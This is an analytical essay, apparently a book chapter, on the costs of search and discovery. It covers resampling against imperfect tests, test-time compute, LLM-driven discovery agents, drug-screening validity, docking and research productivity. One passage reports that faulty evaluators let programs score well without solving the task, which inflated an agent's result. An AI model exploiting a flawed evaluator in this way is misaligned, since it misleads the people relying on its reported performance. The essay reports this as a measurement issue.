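Programs are easier to check because a computer can run them on test cases, but a wrong program can pass an incomplete set of tests. Suppose 20% of a weak model's programs are correct and another 5% are wrong but pass the tests. If the model keeps trying until a program passes, that program has an 80% chance of being correct, no matter how many attempts it took. The weak model therefore can't use this method to match a stronger model that is right 85% of the time on its first attempt.

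Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this limit on two sets of simple programming tasks. Models attempted each task repeatedly until a program passed the original tests, and the researchers then ran a much larger set of tests on that program. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. Many of these models would have been less accurate with unlimited attempts than GPT-4o was with one.

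More attempts can even do harm. If a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right one does good, a passing program is worth using only if its chance of being correct exceeds 80%. Easy tasks usually produce a pass within the first few attempts, so later attempts go to harder tasks, where passing programs are more often wrong. At this ratio of harm to benefit, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models that Stroebl and colleagues examined, even assuming free computation. At higher ratios, it could be zero.

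The limit comes from the tests, so it doesn't apply to formal proofs, where a proof checker accepts only valid ones. The limit also varied between models. When the penalty for errors was lower, some models could make many more attempts before the errors outweighed the gains. Both test sets contained short, simple tasks, which may not resemble work on a large software project.

### A larger model or more computation per question?

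A developer has a similar choice before training. She can train a large model, or train a small one and let it do more work on each question. Training a model with N parameters on X tokens (words or pieces of words) takes about 6NX operations, and generating Y tokens with it takes about 2NY. A model 14 times as large needs 14 times as much computation for both. A small model with the same total budget can therefore generate m times as many tokens for the same questions, where

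6NX + 2NmY = 14(6NX + 2NY), so m = 14 + 39X/Y.

If the large model would generate as many tokens in use as it saw in training, the small model can generate 53 times as many as the large one. That multiple rises to 404 if the large model would generate only a tenth as many tokens as it saw in training, and falls to about 18 if it would generate ten times as many. The small model is therefore most attractive when it will answer few questions, because it saves more training compute per question.

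*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared a version of Google's PaLM 2 with a model about 14 times as large in this way, on 500 high-school competition problems. The smaller model could revise its answers, or search with an evaluator that scored each step of a solution. When total use was low compared with training, the small model with extra work often did better than the large one. When use was high, this held only for the easier questions. On the hardest questions, extra work helped very little, and a larger model worked better. The rate at which training could replace search depended on how hard the question was, whereas in Hex it was steady.

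How the small model used its computation also mattered. Revising one answer tended to work better on easy questions, where the first attempt was usually close, while hard questions needed several different approaches. By choosing a method for each level of difficulty, Snell and colleagues matched the results of picking the best of N independent answers with about a quarter of the computation. But they estimated difficulty from 2,048 sample answers per question and didn't count the computation used to generate them. The large model also gave only one answer to each question, so the comparison doesn't show what it could have done with a few more.

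Later work reported even larger gains. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reported that a model with 1 billion parameters could beat one with 405 billion on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, given enough computation and a suitable search method. The best method again depended on the model, the evaluator and the difficulty of the problem. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, tested eight open models with 7 billion to 235 billion parameters and found that no method was best in every case.

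Like repeated sampling, more elaborate search helps less when answers can't be checked reliably. In tree search, a program extends several partial solutions and spends more computation on those that score well. In their survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude that tree search helps most where the final answer can be checked reliably, as in mathematics and programming.

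### Does reinforcement learning widen what a model can solve?

Companies now train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training makes the kinds of answers that pass a check more likely. This could teach the model to solve new problems, or only raise p on problems it could already solve with enough attempts.

In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after such training. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the original models caught up and often overtook them when both had many attempts. Suppose the original model has a 5% chance per attempt of solving each problem in one half of a set, and a 1% chance for each problem in the other half. Training raises the 5% to 50% and lowers the 1% to zero. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 25% of the set on average and the original solves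 3%. With 100 attempts, the trained model solves 50% and the original solves about 81%.

Later that year, two groups of researchers questioned how far this result extends. Xumeng Wen and colleagues pointed out that a model can reach the right answer to a mathematics problem through faulty reasoning, and that over hundreds of attempts this will sometimes happen. When they also required correct reasoning, the trained models kept their advantage. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model for longer on a wider range of tasks, and reported that it solved some problems that the original model failed to solve however many attempts it had.

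The disagreement is partly about what "can solve" means. As Brown and colleagues note, a model with some chance of producing every possible text would eventually solve every problem. But a searcher with a limited budget gains a great deal if p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, rises from 0.1% to 50%, because the average number of attempts per success falls from 1,000 to two. Yue's result matters most for discovery, where the most valuable problems may be those the model hardly ever solves. Training that concentrates on familiar approaches could remove the rare attempts that work on those problems.

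### Who pays for longer reasoning?

A company pays to train a model once, but reasoning adds a cost to every question. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that much of the progress in reasoning models comes from letting them write longer answers, so better performance brings a recurring cost. In February 2026, Epoch AI disputed how long this cost would last, because the price of reaching a given level of performance has been falling quickly. In November 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated that this price fell by a factor of five to ten each year, with better algorithms accounting for about a factor of three.

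Both sides can be right because they are describing different prices. The price of the best available result can rise each year while the price of matching last year's best falls sharply. Waiting may cut the price of the same answer to a fifth, but anyone who wants to be first to solve an open problem has to pay the current price.

Cheaper inference doesn't necessarily favour weaker models either. Suppose attempts by both models in the earlier example become ten times cheaper, while checks still cost $5. A success then costs $6/0.2 = $30 with the strong model and $5.05/0.02 = $252.50 with the weak one. The weak model goes from 3.7 to 8.4 times as expensive as the strong one, because nearly all of its cost is checking, which hasn't become cheaper.

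### Programs that search for discoveries

FunSearch (Google DeepMind, 2023) and its successor AlphaEvolve (2025) use language models to search for new results in mathematics and computing. Both repeat three steps. A language model receives some of the best programs so far and proposes a new one. An evaluator runs the program and scores the result. A selection rule then determines which programs to keep and which to show the model next. Unlike in repeated sampling, each attempt can therefore start from earlier successes.

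One of FunSearch's problems was to choose as many points as possible from a grid with three positions along each axis, with no three on a line. The language model wrote short rules for ranking the points, and a fixed program added them in that order, skipping any that would complete a line of three. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, compared with the previous record of 496. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) reports that AlphaEvolve improved the best known results on about a fifth of more than fifty open problems.

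AlphaEvolve's developers reported that FunSearch used millions of samples from small language models, while thousands were enough for AlphaEvolve, which uses stronger models and gives them more information. The two systems worked on different problems, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a better model. A thousandfold reduction in samples also makes much slower tests practical. FunSearch needed tests that took minutes at most, while AlphaEvolve could use tests that ran for hours.

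In both systems, people designed the selection rule in advance. Farahbakhsh and colleagues cite a comparison in which none of 30 such fixed strategies, given equal budgets, reliably beat a simple baseline. In their system, AgentDiscover, the language model plans the search. It can look up any earlier attempt in a database, run its own experiments, and decide what to try next. When it stops making progress, or its record of the session becomes too expensive to reread, a new session starts with the same database.

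One task was to make a program run in as few steps as possible on a simulated processor. All the systems used the language model Claude Opus 5. In the table, OpenEvolve follows AlphaEvolve's method, EvoX can change its selection rule within set limits, and CORAL also lets the model direct the search.

| Spending on the language model | OpenEvolve | EvoX | CORAL | AgentDiscover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
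| $25 | 1,248 | 1,225 | 1,257 | 1,016 |
| $50 | 1,213 | 1,153 | 1,214 | 976 |
| $100 | 1,174 | 1,098 | 1,148 | 960 |

With $25, AgentDiscover did better than the other systems with $100. Quadrupling its budget reduced the number of steps by only 5.5%. But each figure comes from a single run, and the budget covers only the language model. Some of the other gains were tiny. In one mathematical problem, AgentDiscover lowered a bound to 1.50274, compared with CORAL's 1.50282.

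Farahbakhsh and colleagues also ran four agents in parallel on a scheduling task. The four found good solutions sooner than one agent, but not at a clearly lower cost. It helped more to have a stronger model read the record of the search and write guidance for the next session. With this guidance, the next session beat the previous best within two candidates in 73% of 15 trials, compared with 33% without it. The trials branched from only five original runs, so they aren't fully independent.

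Several evaluators from earlier work contained errors that let programs score well without solving the task. On a signal-processing task, AgentDiscover scored 0.926 with the faulty evaluator and 0.795 after its developers corrected the evaluator. None of the four other systems lost as much, and the correction cut AgentDiscover's lead over the runner-up from 0.103 to 0.016.

### Fewer candidates, better chosen

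Testing more explanations doesn't help if the right one isn't among them, or if the data can't distinguish it from the others. Ma, Gao and colleagues studied this problem in *Learning to Outgrow a Theory* (2026), using 400 simulated systems governed by hidden equations. The searcher began with a family of equations that might lack some mechanism, such as an effect that levels off at high doses, and could run up to 32 experiments to identify the right equations.

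One method added many possible mechanisms to the family, fitted an average of 422 candidate models to the data, and identified the correct mechanism in 77.0% of the systems. The researchers' own method fitted only 46 models and succeeded in 89.5%. It also used fewer experiments, 18.7 on average compared with 26.8.

The method chooses a possible change to the equations together with an experiment to test whether the change is needed. In one example, a straight line and a curve that levels off gave nearly the same predictions over the range already tested, so the searcher couldn't tell them apart by fitting more models to those data. The method therefore ran an experiment 2.6 times beyond the edge of that range, where the predictions differed. When the researchers chose the change and the experiment separately, the success rate fell to 79.5%, so most of the advantage over the larger search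 came from choosing them together.

Ma and colleagues had trained the method on 2,000 similar systems, and the 46 fits don't include that training. The method could also always express the correct mechanism. On 200 further systems whose mechanisms it couldn't express, it correctly reported that its library was insufficient in 88% of cases and supported a wrong model in 5.5%. On two public collections of equations, its identification rate was about 13 percentage points higher than the same rival's.

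Choosing better helped less in AutoDiscovery, a system that looks for surprising patterns in data without being given a research question. In *AUTODISCOVERY*, Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) had a language model propose hypotheses, write code to test them and estimate how likely each one was to be true before and after seeing the result. A finding counted as surprising if the model's estimate shifted from likely true to likely false, or the reverse. A tree search then concentrated on lines of inquiry that had already produced surprises.

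With a budget of 500 hypotheses for each of 21 datasets, the tree search found 5% to 29% more surprises than other search methods. If another method kept finding surprises at its average rate, it could catch up by testing 25 to 145 more hypotheses per dataset. Its rate would probably fall, so it would likely need somewhat more. In a separate evaluation, people with postgraduate training in science or engineering agreed that about two-thirds of the findings were surprising. However, surprise is a weaker standard than importance, and a hypothesis can be surprising because of a peculiarity in one dataset.

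### Open problems in mathematics

Benchmarks with known answers can't measure how much a new discovery costs. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported results on FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model could spend up to $300 or 72 hours on a problem. The best model solved two and the others solved none. Across all attempts, models reportedly solved five problems at a total cost of more than $220,000.

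That is at least $44,000 per solution, although a single pass through all 68 problems costs at most $20,400. The average combines strong and weak models, so a searcher who used only the best one might have paid less. The average also doesn't predict the cost of a sixth solution. If p varies as widely here as on other problem sets, the remaining problems are harder on average than the five that models have solved, and each further solution will take more attempts until a better model raises p.

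## What is a better prediction worth when every test is an experiment?

A language model's attempt at an open problem may cost $300 and take a few days at most. A drug company has to give a compound to patients to find out whether it works, which takes years and many millions of dollars. It can do this for very few compounds, so it chooses them using cheaper tests in computers, cell cultures and animals. These tests are its evaluators, and it has to decide whether to run more of them or make them more accurate.

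### Cheaper screening, costlier drugs

Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved for each billion dollars the industry spent on research, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years. The research cost of a new drug therefore rose nearly a hundredfold. Researchers call this trend Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backwards, because it is the reverse of Moore's law (the steady doubling of transistors on a chip).

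*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) contrasts this decline with huge gains in research tools. During the 1980s and 1990s, new methods increased the number of compounds a chemist could make in a year by perhaps 800 times. DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster after the 1970s, and the cost of screening a compound library against a protein fell tenfold from the mid-1990s. Yet drug candidates became more likely to fail in clinical trials than they had been in the 1970s, and failures account for most of the cost of each successful drug.

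The decline seems to have ended around 2010. The FDA's main drug centre approved 21 new drugs that year, 59 in 2018 and 50 in 2024. Companies also spent more, so approvals per dollar rose less than the number of approvals. Scannell and Bosley attribute the rise to better laboratory models of certain cancers and of rare diseases with simple genetic causes. Genetic tests let researchers match such a model to the patients whose disease it resembles.

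### More candidates or a better score?

Scannell and Bosley explain the puzzle with a model in which each candidate has a score, such as how strongly it binds to a protein, and a true value as a medicine. As in the earlier formula for imperfect evaluators, both are normally distributed, and their correlation is the score's predictive validity. The company advances candidates whose scores exceed one threshold, and a candidate succeeds if its true value exceeds another. The model gives the share of advanced candidates that succeed, whereas the earlier formula gave the average quality of the winner.

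The number of candidates screened determines the first threshold. A company that screens 1,000 candidates per advance can advance only the top thousandth, and one that screens 10,000 can advance only the top ten-thousandth. The table shows what the model implies if 1% of all candidates would succeed.

| Predictive validity | Share that succeed, 1,000 screened per candidate advanced | Share that succeed, 10,000 screened per candidate advanced |
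|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5% | 6% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 35% |
| 0.6 | 35% | 52% |

At a validity of 0.4, screening ten times as many candidates increases the share from 14% to 21%, while raising the validity to 0.5 increases it to 23%. Scannell and Bosley found that over much of the range they examined, raising the correlation by 0.1 helped more than a tenfold increase in screening. A tenfold increase also adds much less when the score is poor, about one percentage point at a validity of 0.2 compared with 17 at 0.6.

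Suppose one in every 1,000 candidates screened advances to trials, and taking it through them costs $100 million. Raising the validity from 0.5 to 0.6 then lowers the average trial cost of a success from about $435 million to $286 million. Scannell, Bosley and colleagues estimate in *Predictive validity in drug discovery* that such an improvement across all the work before human trials could be worth tens, perhaps hundreds, of millions of dollars for each candidate that enters human trials.

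The model compares the effects of the two improvements but not their prices. A company can buy a faster robot, but nobody may know how to build a better animal model of Alzheimer's disease. The results apply mainly to early research, where few candidates would succeed. By the last stage of trials, many of the remaining candidates work, and the main problem is no longer how to screen more of them.

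### Several filters in a row

Drug companies usually put candidates through a series of tests. In one of Scannell and Bosley's examples, each test passes the top tenth of candidates, and a tenth of all candidates are good enough to succeed. A company with a single perfect test would screen ten candidates for each success. In the table, every test has the same correlation with the true value and with the other tests.

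| Tests in a row | Correlation | Candidates screened per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 14 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 33 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 70 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 739 |

The single test at 0.9 passes 1.4 of every 14 candidates, and one of those succeeds, a success rate of about 71%. It does better than three tests at 0.6 on this measure too, and it rejects fewer good candidates. More than half of the candidates that pass all four tests at 0.3 still fail.

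Adding similar tests usually raises the share of passing candidates that succeed, but each test also discards some good ones. A second test that agrees closely with the first but has little correlation with the true value can lower that share. A new animal test therefore isn't valid just because it confirms the results of an older one. Tests that measure different things, such as toxicity and effectiveness, are more informative together, though few candidates will pass both.

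### Did the tests get worse?

Scannell and Bosley suggest that Eroom's law arose partly because the average validity of the tests fell. Once a good test has led to good drugs, researchers have little reason to look for more drugs of that kind. Models of stomach acid secretion, for example, led to safe and effective treatments. Researchers keep using poor tests because the diseases remain uncured. Scannell and Bosley also suspect that companies adopted tests on isolated proteins because these were fast and cheap, without knowing how well the results predicted effects in patients.

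The model shows that a fall in validity could have cancelled large gains in screening, but not that such a fall took place. Nobody has measured the average validity of the tests in use in 1950 and 2010. A proper measurement would require giving patients a representative sample of candidates, including those the tests rejected, but companies give patients only the ones that pass. Scannell and colleagues add that even distinguishing a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.7 with confidence takes hundreds of candidates.

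Rising standards could have produced the same decline, because once a good drug exists, a new one has to improve on it. Suppose validity stays at 0.5 and the company screens 1,000 candidates for each one it advances. If the share of candidates good enough to succeed falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, the share of advanced candidates that succeed falls from 23% to about 5%. If validity falls from 0.5 to 0.2 instead, the effect is almost the same, so we can't tell from approval figures alone which explanation is right.

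Individual diseases provide some support for the hypothesis. Around 1930, researchers tested a few hundred compounds in living animals and found more antibacterial drugs than companies later found by screening about ten million compounds against isolated bacterial targets. But the easiest discoveries had not yet been made when the early researchers began. Hepatitis C gives a cleaner comparison, because the test changed while the disease stayed the same. Drugs that attack the virus directly were impractical to develop until researchers found a way to make its genetic material copy itself reliably in cell cultures.

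### Screening billions of molecules

The model implies that screening more candidates should help if the score is informative. Docking, in which a program scores how well a molecule fits a protein before anyone makes the molecule, can test this on a huge scale because suppliers now list billions of molecules they can make to order.

In *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP*, Mailhot, Holland and colleagues (2026) searched a library of 13.2 billion molecules for inhibitors of AmpC, a bacterial enzyme that breaks down antibiotics. They compared their results with those of two earlier searches for AmpC inhibitors.

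| Library size | Compounds made and tested | Hit rate in their summary |
|---|---|---|
| 99 million | 44 | 2% |
| 1.7 billion | 1,521 | 25% |
| 13.2 billion | 241 | 37% |

The increase from 2% is probably misleading. That figure counts only one of the 44 compounds, but five (11%) measurably inhibited the enzyme. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025), which reports the second search, found only a twofold improvement over the first. It also found that hit rates stabilized only after several hundred tests. Five hits in 44 are consistent with a true rate of about 4% to 25%.

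Hit rates also depend on how strong an inhibitor has to be to count as a hit. Stronger inhibitors work at lower concentrations. In the largest search, 106 of the 241 compounds (44%) met a lenient standard of 400 micromolar, but only 50 (21%) met a stricter standard of 40 micromolar.

A comparison of equal samples is more reliable. Mailhot and colleagues compared 187 compounds from their search with the 187 top-scoring tested compounds from the 1.7-billion-compound search. The larger library produced 27 inhibitors stronger than 13 micromolar, and the smaller one produced 11. An eightfold increase in library size produced about two and a half times as many strong inhibitors in a sample of the same size. The best inhibitor in the larger library's sample was almost four times as strong as the best in the smaller library's.

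### Searching without scoring everything

Docking all 13.2 billion molecules, at about 30 seconds of processor time each, would keep 5,000 processors busy for two and a half years. Mailhot and colleagues designed ChemSTEP to find most of the top-scoring molecules with much less computation. The program first docks a random sample to estimate the cutoff for a top score, which they set at about the best 1 in 250,000. It then picks 100 top scorers, called beacons, that differ as much as possible from one another. It searches the whole library for molecules similar to a beacon, which is much faster than docking, and docks about a million of them. It then picks new beacons from the new top scorers and repeats the process.

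Each new beacon resembles an earlier one, but after many rounds the search can reach molecules very different from those it started with. In 100 repeated runs, ChemSTEP found half of the top-scoring molecules by docking 0.03% of the library, 80% by docking 0.15%, and about 92% by docking 0.5%. Going from 80% to 92% took more than twice as much docking as finding the first 80%. The strongest inhibitor usually appeared early, in the fifth round on average.

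The 241 tested compounds all came from the top scorers, so the researchers could check whether the program found the molecules that mattered. In their summary, they report that it retrieved 80% of the 241 after docking 0.5% of the library. In the main run, it had found 187 of them, or 78%, after docking 0.21%.

These percentages leave out the initial random sample, which was 1% of the library. Mailhot and colleagues report a speedup of 383 for the main run, which is the share of top scorers found (about 80%) divided by the share of the library docked. Including the sample raises the share docked to 1.2% and lowers the speedup to about 67. Their sample was about five times as large as their own rule recommends. With the recommended 25 million molecules, the speedup would have been about 200. The sample doesn't have to grow with the library, so it would matter less in a search of a trillion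 molecules.

AmpC binds almost only negatively charged molecules, so the researchers took another shortcut by docking only the 360 million of these and automatically giving every other molecule a bad score. They have not yet tried the method on a library this large without that shortcut, or on another protein at this scale.

ChemSTEP reduces the computation needed for the search but doesn't make docking scores more accurate. It can't find a good molecule that the docking program scores badly, and it finds molecules that the program overrates. Mailhot and colleagues report that such errors start to appear beyond about the top one in a million, which limits how much a larger library can help without more accurate scores.

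A larger library doesn't always raise the hit rate either. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* (Rachman, Iliopoulos-Tsoutsouvas and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for molecules that bind to a receptor involved in inflammation and pain. Of the 34 compounds tested from a library of 7 million molecules, 6 were hits, compared with 49 of the 290 tested from a library of 2.6 billion. Both rates are about 17%, although the paper's summary reports an improvement. With only 34 tests, the true rate for the smaller library could be from about 7% to 35%.

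The larger library produced stronger compounds. Its best receptor-activating compound bound more than 14 times as strongly as the best hit from the smaller library. The two searches also used different shapes of the receptor, so library size may not explain the whole difference.

Rachman and colleagues also ran a search that used less computation per molecule. They docked 1.6 billion molecules but tried only a quarter as many positions and shapes for each as in the other two searches. They tested 151 compounds and confirmed 16 of them (11%) as hits. The true hit rate may be higher, since they fully tested only 22 of the 49 compounds that looked promising at first.

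Even a strong inhibitor of an isolated enzyme is only a starting point for a drug. The docking experiments show that the score predicts binding, but not how well binding predicts benefit to patients. If binding is only weakly correlated with benefit, a larger library won't produce many more drugs.

### When better prediction leads to more tests

A better predictive model might be expected to reduce testing, since it finds a success sooner. In the model of prioritised search by Agrawal and colleagues, where a company works down a ranked list of candidates until one succeeds, it can also increase testing. Let q₁ be the chance of success for the first candidate on the list, q₂ for the second, and so on. If a success is worth v and a test costs c, the company should stop when v·q falls below c. Its expected profit is

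Σ S(z − 1)·(v·q_z − c),

where z is a candidate's place on the list, S(z − 1) is the chance that all the earlier tests failed, and the sum runs over every candidate worth testing.

Suppose a success is worth $100 and a test costs $2, so a candidate is worth testing if its chance of success is at least 2%. The old predictive model gives 20 candidates a 3% chance each and thousands of others about 1%. One improved model gives those 20 a 5% chance each and finds 20 more with a 3% chance. Another shows that five of the original 20 have an 11% chance each and the other 15 have almost none.

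| | Old model | Model that finds more good candidates | Model that rules out more bad ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most tests worth running | 20 | 40 | 5 |
| Chance of a success | 46% | 81% | 44% |
| Average number of tests | 15.2 | 18.3 | 4.0 |
| Average profit | $15 | $44 | $36 |

Better prediction leads to more tests when it raises enough candidates above the 2% threshold, and to fewer when it mainly exposes bad candidates that the company would otherwise have tested. In the last column, the company gives up after five failures, so the chance of a discovery falls slightly even though profit more than doubles. A public funder that values discoveries more than the company does might want it to keep testing.

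The gain also depends on how many tests a laboratory can run. If it can run only five, the model that finds more good candidates raises the chance of a success from 14% to 23%, far less than the rise from 46% to 81% without the limit. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that AI may bring little benefit without investment in testing. They note that governments have begun to fund "self-driving labs", in which an AI system proposes an experiment, a robot carries it out, and the system uses the result to choose the next.

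### Predicted crystals and a robot laboratory

In materials research, predictions can quickly outnumber tests. In November 2023, Amil Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind published 2.2 million predicted crystal structures, of which they judged 381,000 to be the most stable. They judged stability from calculated energies, which don't establish whether anyone can make a crystal or would find it useful.

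At the same time, Nathan Szymanski and colleagues described the A-Lab, a robot laboratory in Berkeley, California. Its robots mixed and heated powders, a program identified the products from X-ray patterns, and the system changed the recipe after a failure. They reported that the lab made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. At that pace, the lab would need about 300 years to attempt all 381,000 crystals.

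Josh Leeman and colleagues re-examined the A-Lab's results in 2024 and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. They found that the automated X-ray analysis was often unreliable. The predictions also gave each kind of atom its own fixed positions in the crystal, but in real materials similar atoms often share positions at random. About two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered compounds that chemists already knew. The robots could run experiments quickly, but the lab's count of discoveries depended on automated analysis that couldn't reliably identify new materials.

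Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reviewed the DeepMind predictions in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Some of the predicted compounds may still prove valuable, but researchers will need better ways to choose which ones to make.

### AI-designed drugs in patients

Drug trials give a more direct measure of whether AI improves the choice of candidates. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted the results of AI-discovered drugs up to the end of 2023. In phase I trials, which mainly test safety, 21 of 24 succeeded, well above the usual rate. In phase II trials, which give the first substantial evidence of whether a drug works, 4 of 10 succeeded, about the same as other drugs. Ten trials are too few to rule out either a large improvement or no improvement. But the results would fit a situation in which AI had become good at designing safe molecules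 with drug-like properties, but not yet better at predicting which biological targets matter in a disease.

Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the target and the molecule for rentosertib, a closely watched candidate treatment for a fatal scarring of the lungs. In a trial of 71 patients published in 2025, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost an average of 20. Each group had fewer than 20 patients, so the true effect could be much smaller. The same year, the company Recursion stopped developing REC-994, a candidate treatment for a disease of blood vessels in the brain, after longer follow-up did not confirm early signs of benefit.

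No regulator had approved an AI-designed drug by the end of 2025. The closest was zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that succeeded in two large phase III trials that year, according to its owner, Takeda. Its designers relied heavily on physics-based simulation, so people disagree about whether it counts as an AI drug. Zasocitinib blocks a protein that an approved drug had already shown to be an effective target for treating psoriasis, so its designers knew from the start that a molecule that blocked it well would probably help patients.

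## Is each discovery costing more than the last?

The rising research cost of new drugs may be part of a wider pattern. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, looked for similar trends in the rest of the US economy and found them in almost every field they examined. They start from an identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

Research productivity is the rate of improvement in a field divided by the research effort spent on it. If raising crop yields by 2% a year used to take 100 researchers and now takes 200, research productivity has halved, even though yields are growing at the same rate.

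To measure effort, the economists divide research spending by the average pay of highly educated workers. If such workers earn $100,000, a field that spends $1 billion counts as having 10,000 researchers. This measure includes spending on equipment as well as people, and it doesn't count pay rises as extra effort. For the whole economy, they measure improvement by the growth of total factor productivity, the part of output that the amount of labour and capital doesn't explain. In the working-paper version (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), research effort rises 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while productivity growth falls by a little less than half. Research productivity therefore falls by a factor of 41.

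### Chips, crops and medicine

The number of transistors that fit on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then. Bloom and colleagues estimated the number of researchers from chip companies' research spending. For conglomerates such as IBM, they counted spending in proportion to the share of patents that concerned semiconductors.

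| Field | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | Years to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 13 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 10 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −9.9% or −6.2% | 7 or 11 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | −3.4% or +1.3% | 21, or no fall |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | 20 |
| Cancer survival, per publication | 1975–2006 | −0.6% | 116 |
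| Cancer survival, per clinical trial | 1975–2006 | −5.7% | 12 |

The table gives two figures for each crop because research on pests and disease may or may not count as effort to raise yields. With that research included, cotton is the only case in the table where research became more productive. Yields also depend on weather and on what farmers plant, but an essay published by the OECD reports that broader measures of agricultural technology have slowed too, and that a changing climate or more pests can't easily explain the slowdown.

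The medical results depend even more on the measure. Each clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one in 2006. The decline almost vanishes when measured per publication. Neither trials nor publications are a steady unit of effort, since both vary in size. Five-year survival rates are also an imperfect measure of progress, because they improve when doctors merely detect cancers earlier. Research productivity for cancer rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s before it fell.

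### What a halving every 13 years implies

If research productivity halves every 13 years, steady growth requires the number of researchers to double every 13 years. After a century, that means about 200 times as many researchers. If one worker in 200 did research at the start and the workforce stayed the same size, every worker would be a researcher by then.

If the number of researchers stopped growing, growth would fade, but more slowly than these figures suggest. In one kind of model that Bloom and colleagues find broadly consistent with their evidence, research gets harder as discoveries accumulate, so a slower pace of discovery also slows the decline. The model is

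growth rate = α·A^(−β)·S,

where A is the level of technology, S is the number of researchers, α is a constant and β measures how quickly research gets harder. For the whole economy they estimate β at 3.4, so a 1% improvement in technology lowers research productivity by about 3.4%. If growth starts at 1.5% a year and S stays constant, growth after t years is 1.5%/(1 + 0.051t). It takes about 20 years to halve and another 39 to halve again.

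For chips, β is only 0.2. Each time chip density doubles, the effort needed to double it again at the same pace rises by a factor of 2^0.2, or about 15%. When productivity doubles across the whole economy, the effort needed for the next doubling rises more than tenfold. Research productivity fell faster in chips only because chips improved so much faster. However, doubling chip density is worth far less than doubling what an economy produces from the same labour and capital.

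Progress can also be measured in absolute gains, and Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the working paper, asks why percentages should be the benchmark. Chip density rose about three-million-fold over the period, so the number of transistors each researcher added per chip rose by a factor of more than 100,000. Bloom and colleagues concede that their definition of an idea is a convenience, and that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Their results therefore show that each further percentage gain takes more work, but whether each discovery also takes more work depends on how large a gain counts as a discovery.

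### Have researchers already made the easy discoveries?

Searchers who test the most promising candidates first are left with worse ones later, and even in Kortum's model of random draws, new records become rarer as attempts accumulate. If this explains the decline, research productivity should fall as more discoveries are made in a field, whoever does the research, and recover when a new instrument or theory opens up new candidates. The rise and fall of research productivity in cancer fits this pattern, but a single case could also fit many other explanations.

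New fields could replace exhausted ones, as semiconductors and gene editing followed steam and electric power, but they haven't appeared fast enough to prevent a steep decline. The figures for the whole economy include the benefits of new fields and still show that decline.

Better thinking would still help in this case, but it would have to keep improving. In terms of the c/p formula, the hit rate p halves every 13 years, so a fixed number of researchers could sustain growth only if the factor by which thinking multiplies p doubled every 13 years.

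### The burden of knowledge

In 2009 the economist Benjamin Jones proposed that researchers have to learn more before they can contribute anything new. He called this the burden of knowledge, and used it to explain his finding that inventors were getting their first patents at a later age and working in larger teams.

Later starts alone can't explain much of the decline. Someone who begins research at 30 instead of 25 and retires at 65 loses an eighth of her career. She would have to begin at 45 for her research productivity to halve. The larger effect would have to come from specialisation. If a problem one person could once solve now needs four people who each know a quarter of the background, output per researcher falls to a quarter.

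Larger teams could also result from expensive equipment or easier communication. If the burden of knowledge is a cause, training times and teams should grow most in fields where the newest work builds on the most earlier work, and newcomers should do unusually well when a new theory makes old expertise obsolete. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, note that Jones linked his trends to economic growth through a model rather than data on output.

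Machine intelligence would help most if this explanation is right, because a program that has already absorbed the literature could skip the training and combine specialties that no one person can master. But if the easy discoveries have already been made, reading faster won't create more of them.

### Duplicated and misdirected effort

When more people search the same space, some of them will test the same candidates. Bloom and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that useful effort is proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power 0.75, so doubling the researchers adds only 68%. Under this assumption, research productivity halves every 17 years instead of every 13, because duplication accounts for part of the decline. But doubling useful effort then takes about 2.5 times as many researchers, so the number needed for steady growth still doubles about every 13 years.

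Researchers can also repeat each other's failures. Companies rarely publish theirs, so a rival may pay to reach the same dead end. *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019) cites work by Ufuk Akcigit and Qingmin Liu suggesting that repeated dead ends explain part of the decline in drug research. Other money may go to research that was never meant to produce much growth, such as work that protects an established company's position.

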